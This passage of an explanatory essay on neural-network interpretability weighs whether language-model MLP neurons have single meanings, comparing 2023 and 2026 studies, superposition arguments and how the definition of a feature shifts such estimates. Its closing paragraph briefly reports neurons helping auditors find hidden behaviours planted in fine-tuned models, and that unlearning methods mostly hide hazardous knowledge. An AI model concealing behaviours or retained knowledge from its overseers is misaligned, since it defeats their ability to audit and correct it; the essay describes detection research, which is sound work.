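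Counting clean poles separately can miss superposition. If a neuron's positive pole detects one thing and its negative pole detects something unrelated, both poles are clean, but the neuron stores two features in one dimension, as in the opposite pairs that Elhage and colleagues found in small networks. A layer made up entirely of such neurons would have a perfect score for clean poles and twice as many features as neurons. The 90% figure therefore limits how many features share a pole, but does not establish whether a layer has more features than neurons.

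The paper also reports that the latents of a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, which suggests that the dictionary had not disentangled anything. The comparison depends on the dictionary's width, since latents respond more narrowly in larger dictionaries.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch, according to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata accepted that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Superposition would show up in those combinations, such as the sums of three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues needed to recognise "social security".

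### Weak activations and modes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, offers more systematic evidence from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the experts the router had chosen and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron has most of its effect when its activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, so a description of the neuron can focus on those cases.

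Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different functions a neuron has in those cases. They traced which earlier neurons had caused each activation and which later neurons used it, then grouped activations with similar circuits into what they call modes. Two texts on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

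Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
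- A model used the description to write new text. The text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass. The description "mentions Colorado" separates passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron also responds to tornadoes, because few random passages mention tornadoes. The third test is harder to pass by accident, because the description has to identify what excites the neuron well enough to surpass billions of real examples. But even a description that passes may miss other things that excite the neuron.

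Random directions and transformers with random weights can also seem interpretable, so good descriptions alone would not show that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions, each a mix of many neurons, as baselines in their analysis of modes. If single neurons have clearly fewer modes than random directions, they are closer to the units in which the model computes. If random directions have just as few, the small number of modes reflects the text or the way the researchers grouped the circuits.

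The choice of text could also make neurons seem to respond to fewer things than they do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The concern is reasonable, because Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed specific to one compound word until they tested them on more text. It also matters for safety, since developers most need to predict a model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

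### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron may respond to many kinds of text and still contribute the same thing each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore judge neurons by what they add to the residual stream. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases it makes "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

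This approach gives a sharper test of superposition than looking at the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron helps to process two unrelated features, such as "French" and "dog", which later layers read along different directions. Its vector then has to include part of both directions, so a French text would also add a little "dog", which other neurons would have to cancel. In the absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues, one shared neuron caused this kind of error and another cancelled it.

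Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. If most neurons were shared in this way, the figure should have been much higher.

The result depends on recognising the concepts in a neuron's output. A vector with no recognisable meaning could be a mixture of many concepts, but it would presumably not count as two unrelated ones. A feature spread over dozens of neurons might also contribute too little to each output to be noticed. The test is best at ruling out neurons with two or three clear, unrelated outputs, which is how *Zoom In* described polysemantic neurons.

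They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

This fits the idea that a model can store more facts than it has neurons by combining neurons with clear meanings, without making each neuron represent unrelated features.

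The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's two publications, extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

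In all four families of dense models, which have no router, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
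| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The Goodfire model also looks less sparse when the count includes the shared expert, which is active on every token. Tigges and colleagues removed no neurons from that expert, and reported that the model kept 7.8% of the active neurons in the chosen experts. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss.

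The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons there will respond mostly to code, even if they would also respond to many other inputs. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the tokens. This suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting. The reply did not repeat this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

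These numbers weaken the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. They do not measure whether each neuron has one meaning, despite the reply's title. A larger model might use more neurons per token because its neurons are more specific, as Cammarata found in vision models. A study that labels neurons would test the 90% estimate more directly, and inneratom-ai plans to publish one.

The rising number does make it harder to explain a whole computation. Even with a correct description of every neuron, someone explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would still have to account for 286,000 of them. The circuits of Arora and colleagues are much smaller because they explain only one choice, such as "have" over "has", rather than everything the model does on that token.

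### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

If most neurons serve one function each, superposition is not needed to explain them. It could still occur in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Linsefors (2026) takes this position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, for well-trained models close to full capacity.

Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. Some empirical support comes from a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the method finds all the components, those layers have enough neurons that components don't have to share them.

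The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B needs compression because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing into it. The model has 32 MLP layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total, and the stream has 4,096 dimensions. That makes 112 output vectors per dimension, or 3.5 for a single layer. Since at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, most of the output vectors must overlap with others, even if each neuron represents only one feature.

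Clean neurons would even make the stream resemble the small networks with known features. The MLP layers' total contribution to the stream is

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_d w_d,

with d = 458,752. This is the sum that the theorems assume, with neurons in place of features. If each neuron stands for one thing, researchers have the list of candidate features that they lacked when they trained dictionaries. It also fits the early definition of a feature as something to which a large enough network would dedicate a neuron.

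But the arithmetic alone does not show that the stream holds more than 4,096 recoverable features. It depends only on the model's dimensions, so it would also hold for a Llama with random weights. The overlap could come from duplication. If 112 neurons wrote along each of 4,096 perpendicular directions, the stream would have 4,096 features and no superposition. Some duplication is likely, because Shone and Dunlap found that output vectors keep roughly the same meaning across layers, so neurons in different layers can add to the same concept.

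Recovering individual neurons' activations from the final stream is also a problem. If Llama needs the same share of its neurons on each token as the largest Gemma 3 model, 21.5%, then about 99,000 neurons are active. If their output directions were random and their activations similar in size, the interference in reading one neuron would be about √(99,000/4,096), or nearly five, times that neuron's own contribution. A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation would not help, because there are more active neurons than dimensions. For the interference to be a tenth of the signal, only about 41 neurons could be active.

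However, later layers do not need to recover each neuron. If 100 neurons all add "John" along the same direction, together they contribute 100 times as much as one neuron, far above the interference. The features in the stream could therefore be concepts that many neurons write together, and nobody knows whether there are more or fewer than 4,096 of these concepts. To find out, researchers would have to group the neurons by what they write and test how many of the resulting concepts a decoder can read at once.

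The crowded stream also complicates the study of circuits. The direct connection between a neuron and one in a later layer depends on the inner product of the vector the first writes and a vector the second reads. Two layers of Llama have about 206 million such connections, but with one reading vector per neuron, only about 117 million numbers determine them, so they cannot all vary independently. As a result, some neurons will have a strong connection that serves no purpose.

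Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights. They note that these would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features would still affect one another through the narrow stream. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen that many connections between dictionary latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens, because the two latents were never active together. To study interference weights, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the model's output and whether that effect helps.

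## How the definition of a feature decides what is monosemantic

Published estimates of how many neurons have a single meaning range from almost none in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Models and tools improved in those three years, but the researchers also counted different things. Whether researchers judge a neuron to have a single meaning depends on which features it could respond to, which texts they examine, and which of its activations they count.

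### One meaning relative to a list

Suppose a list of features sorts every input into exactly one category, as a list of languages roughly does. Let qᵢ be the share of a neuron's total activation that comes from inputs in category i. The neuron is monosemantic relative to the list if the largest qᵢ is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance such as 5%.

Splitting a category divides its share into smaller shares with the same total, so the largest share on the list falls or stays the same. Merging categories raises the largest share or leaves it unchanged. The same neuron can therefore count as monosemantic under a coarse list of categories and polysemantic under a finer one.

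Two units that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer show this. Their latent for Arabic script also responds to Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. The neuron that correlates best with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The table shows whether each unit's strong activations count as monosemantic.

| List of features | Latent for Arabic script | Best-matching neuron |
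|---|---|---|
| English, any other language | Monosemantic | Monosemantic |
| Scripts, such as Arabic, Cyrillic and Korean | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| Languages, such as Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Korean | Polysemantic | Polysemantic |

The latent is cleaner than the neuron only in the middle row. That row may well be the most useful, but the two units do not determine which row to use.

The word "monosemantic" becomes useless when features are defined too broadly or too narrowly. If the only feature is "any text", every neuron is monosemantic, and if every input is its own feature, every neuron that responds to more than one input is polysemantic. A researcher can also make any neuron monosemantic by counting "whatever activates this neuron" as a feature, so features have to be defined independently of the neuron.

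A stricter test makes it harder to count a neuron as monosemantic by describing it with a broad category. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on *all and only* the texts that refer to some concept. If a neuron responds to Korean and Russian but not to French, the description "non-English text" satisfies "only" but not "all". The Arabic latent also fails "all", because in several examples it was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a second Arabic latent was active.

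### Three figures that measure different things

The lowest of the well-known figures comes from Bricken and colleagues. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The rubric covered Jermyn's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activate the unit and the tokens the unit makes more likely. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning Jermyn could form no hypothesis about it. This shows that the typical neuron is hard to interpret, but not that it has several meanings.

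A second figure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's neurons and then use each explanation to predict the neuron's activations. An explanation's score measures how well the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata writes that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. OpenAI also reported that over 1,000 neurons, or roughly 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, so the choice of threshold alone changes the result about fivefold.

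These scores depend on GPT-4 as well as on the neurons. Average scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones.

On the other hand, some explanations may have scored too well. Leo Gao, who worked on the project, noticed that they tended to be too broad. According to EleutherAI, a research group, this kind of score depends mainly on whether an explanation covers the neuron's activations, and random texts rarely reveal that it covers too much. For example, if a neuron responds only to Korean, a mostly English sample will contain few French or Russian passages on which the explanation "non-English text" fails. When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* applied its stricter test to GPT-4's explanations, even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

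The highest figure is Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In smaller samples of strong activations, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. This is a weaker requirement, because a pole with two related jobs also meets it.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Bills and colleagues | Cammarata |
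|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | GPT-2 | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | One sign of a neuron |
| Activations examined | Evenly spread from zero to the maximum | The strongest, plus random samples | Mainly strong ones |
| Judge | One researcher | GPT-4 | Preliminary audits by Cammarata's team |
| What counts as success | A confident, specific and consistent explanation | A short explanation that predicts the activations | One main job, with minor related jobs allowed |
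| Result | Median score of 0 out of 14 | About 1.7% of neurons | About 90% of poles |

Part of the rise is probably real. A better architecture made Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 far easier to interpret, and Bills and colleagues got better explanations from models they trained with different activation functions. Tools have also improved.

But none of the three studies applied both an old criterion and a new one to the same neurons, so nobody can say how much of the rise comes from the models and how much from the criterion. Repeating the 2026 audits on GPT-2, or scoring neurons in Qwen3-32B with the 2023 rubric, could help separate the two. The comparison between neurons and latents within the study by Bricken and colleagues, where latents had a median score of 12, is more reliable because the same person scored both with the same rubric.

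Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles makes an especially large difference. If 90% of poles are clean, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have two clean poles, depending on how often the bad poles occur in the same neuron. Since a neuron's two clean poles can have unrelated roles, the share of neurons with a single role could be anywhere from zero to 90%. The distinction matters little for the models from 2023, because their activation functions remove or greatly shrink negative values.

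### The Titanic neuron

Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to text about sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Whether this neuron is monosemantic depends on how much its weak activations count.

Suppose the neuron is active on 1,000 tokens, with strength 10 on 100 tokens about the Titanic and strength 1 on the other 900, which are about voyages and steam engines.

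| How to weigh the activations | Share that concerns the Titanic |
|---|---|
| Count every active token equally | 10% |
| Weigh each token by strength | 53% |
| Weigh each token by squared strength | 92% |
| Count only tokens above half the maximum strength | 100% |

A researcher could report any of these as the neuron's purity. Purity also depends on what counts as a strong activation. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps only the 100 Titanic tokens, while the top fifth of active tokens includes 200, half of them about other things. Cammarata is wary of using one cutoff for all neurons and prefers to follow each neuron's own range.

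One good reason to give strong activations more weight is that neurons in the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied had most of their influence at the extremes of their range. But weak activations can add up. In the invented example, the 900 weak tokens have nearly as much total activation as the 100 strong ones.

Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest activations, so Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored each interval separately. Their latents also looked less monosemantic when weakly active. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active. Bricken and colleagues suggest that such inconsistency might mean a latent's direction is slightly off. Anyone who counts weak activations as evidence against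 neurons should therefore do the same for latents.

The competing definitions of a feature also give different verdicts on the Titanic neuron:

- If features are properties that people can interpret, "the Titanic", "sea voyages" and "steam engines" are three features, but "ocean travel in the age of steam" is one.
- If features are the neurons of a larger network, the answer depends on whether that network gives voyages and steam engines neurons of their own. Larger versions of Cammarata's vision model did divide broad neurons into specific ones.
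- If a feature is a direction with a continuous value, the neuron could measure how closely a text resembles one about the Titanic. Voyages and steam engines would then be low values of one feature. The cost is that a later layer can't tell from this neuron alone whether a low value came from a voyage or an engine.

Cammarata's team also found activations that seemed unrelated to the Titanic, but in many of them the next word was "boat". Their tool had missed this because it examined only the text before each activation. The neuron would look more mixed if the list of features described only the preceding text than if it also included the next word.

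### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap's neuron promotes "John" both for a password cracker and for a Gospel author, so it is polysemantic if judged by its inputs and monosemantic if judged by its output.

The neuron responds to both computer security and the Bible, so it is polysemantic if features are topics. If features are the tokens it promotes, it is monosemantic, because it promotes the same name for both topics. If features are the people and things a name refers to, its output is ambiguous again, because the Gospel author and the password cracker share only a name.

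Defining a feature by its computational role, as Tigges and colleagues do when they group activations by circuit, does not clearly settle the case either. Different earlier neurons presumably respond to the two subjects, while the later computation may be much the same. The neuron could then have one role or two, depending on how much weight the grouping gives to what activates the neuron and to what the neuron affects.

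Shone and Dunlap also note that the neuron's activation is always negative when its gate, the part that lets large activations through, is open. The neuron therefore always promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. Only one of its two poles has a substantial effect, so an audit that weights both equally would count one that hardly matters.

Conversely, a neuron can have one obvious trigger but an uncertain role. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron could signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The explanation "activates on full stops" would get a perfect score either way. If the neuron did both jobs, it would be monosemantic by its inputs but polysemantic by its role.

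One advantage of judging a neuron by its output is that later layers receive only what the neuron writes. But a test based on output can be lenient. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% is the share of sampled cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts *at once*. Because it is a share of cases rather than neurons, and doesn't measure how varied a neuron's inputs are, it doesn't show that 99% of neurons are monosemantic.

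### The same neuron on different texts

Whether a neuron looks monosemantic can also depend on which text a researcher examines. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They computed activation vectors for about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, then looked for patterns among the ten sentences that activated a given neuron most strongly.

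Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described events on particular dates, and in novels, characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron. Across the four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

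They also compared neurons with random directions. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-scoring set or a random sample.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top scores along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sample of sentences | 29 | 14% |

A pattern among the sentences that most activate a neuron is no evidence that the neuron is a better unit than a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns largely to BERT's tendency to place similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic. Different datasets occupy different regions of the space, so these neighbours differ from one dataset to another. The judgements were also somewhat noisy, because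 some judges found patterns much more readily than others.

The samples were small, and the "neurons" were the 768 entries of BERT's final-layer vector, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. There is less reason to expect each of these entries to have its own meaning, so the result does not apply directly to the neurons in the 2026 studies.

Some meanings held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the sentences by a neuron's activation, divided them into fifths, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four datasets, but chance alone would almost never produce a trend in all four. The researchers concluded that BERT has some directions with a general meaning.

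In a post, testingthewaters applies the same concern to the Goodfire studies and asks what text those studies used. The post suggests that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Its list of harder test material also includes system prompts and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that make models behave strangely.

The post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason for doubt but no evidence that the neurons would fail. Still, the doubt is hard to dismiss because rare meanings are easy to overlook. If a neuron's second meaning occurs once in 10 million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it. A larger corpus helps only if someone also checks weaker activations, since the strongest ones may all come from the first meaning.

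### What a claim of monosemanticity should specify

A careful claim that a neuron is monosemantic has to specify the neuron and the model, the list of features, the text, the range of activations and how to weigh them, and whether the features describe the neuron's inputs, its output or its role. An example would be "On 100 million tokens of English web text, at least 95% of this neuron's total positive activation falls on passages about the Titanic, as judged by people who received the definition in advance. For random directions, the best single topic accounts for 20%." Another team could test this claim and might find it false, but "This neuron is monosemantic" is too vague to test.

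Cammarata thinks that little in interpretability depends on an exact percentage. The essay gives one as a broad indication of how orderly a network is, because early reviewers felt lost without even a rough number. Cammarata thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters more. A researcher who knows some of them can guess at others if they are related, but not if the network packed them together arbitrarily.

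A rough number is reasonable for someone deciding whether to study neurons at all, since 85% and 95% would lead to the same decision. It is less useful for comparing models or testing superposition, because both require a consistent way to count.

Much practical work does not require deciding how many meanings a neuron has in general, because the task determines which feature to test for, such as whether a text is harmful. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the texts that activate them, automated descriptions and the words they promote. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. They also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear only to hide it.
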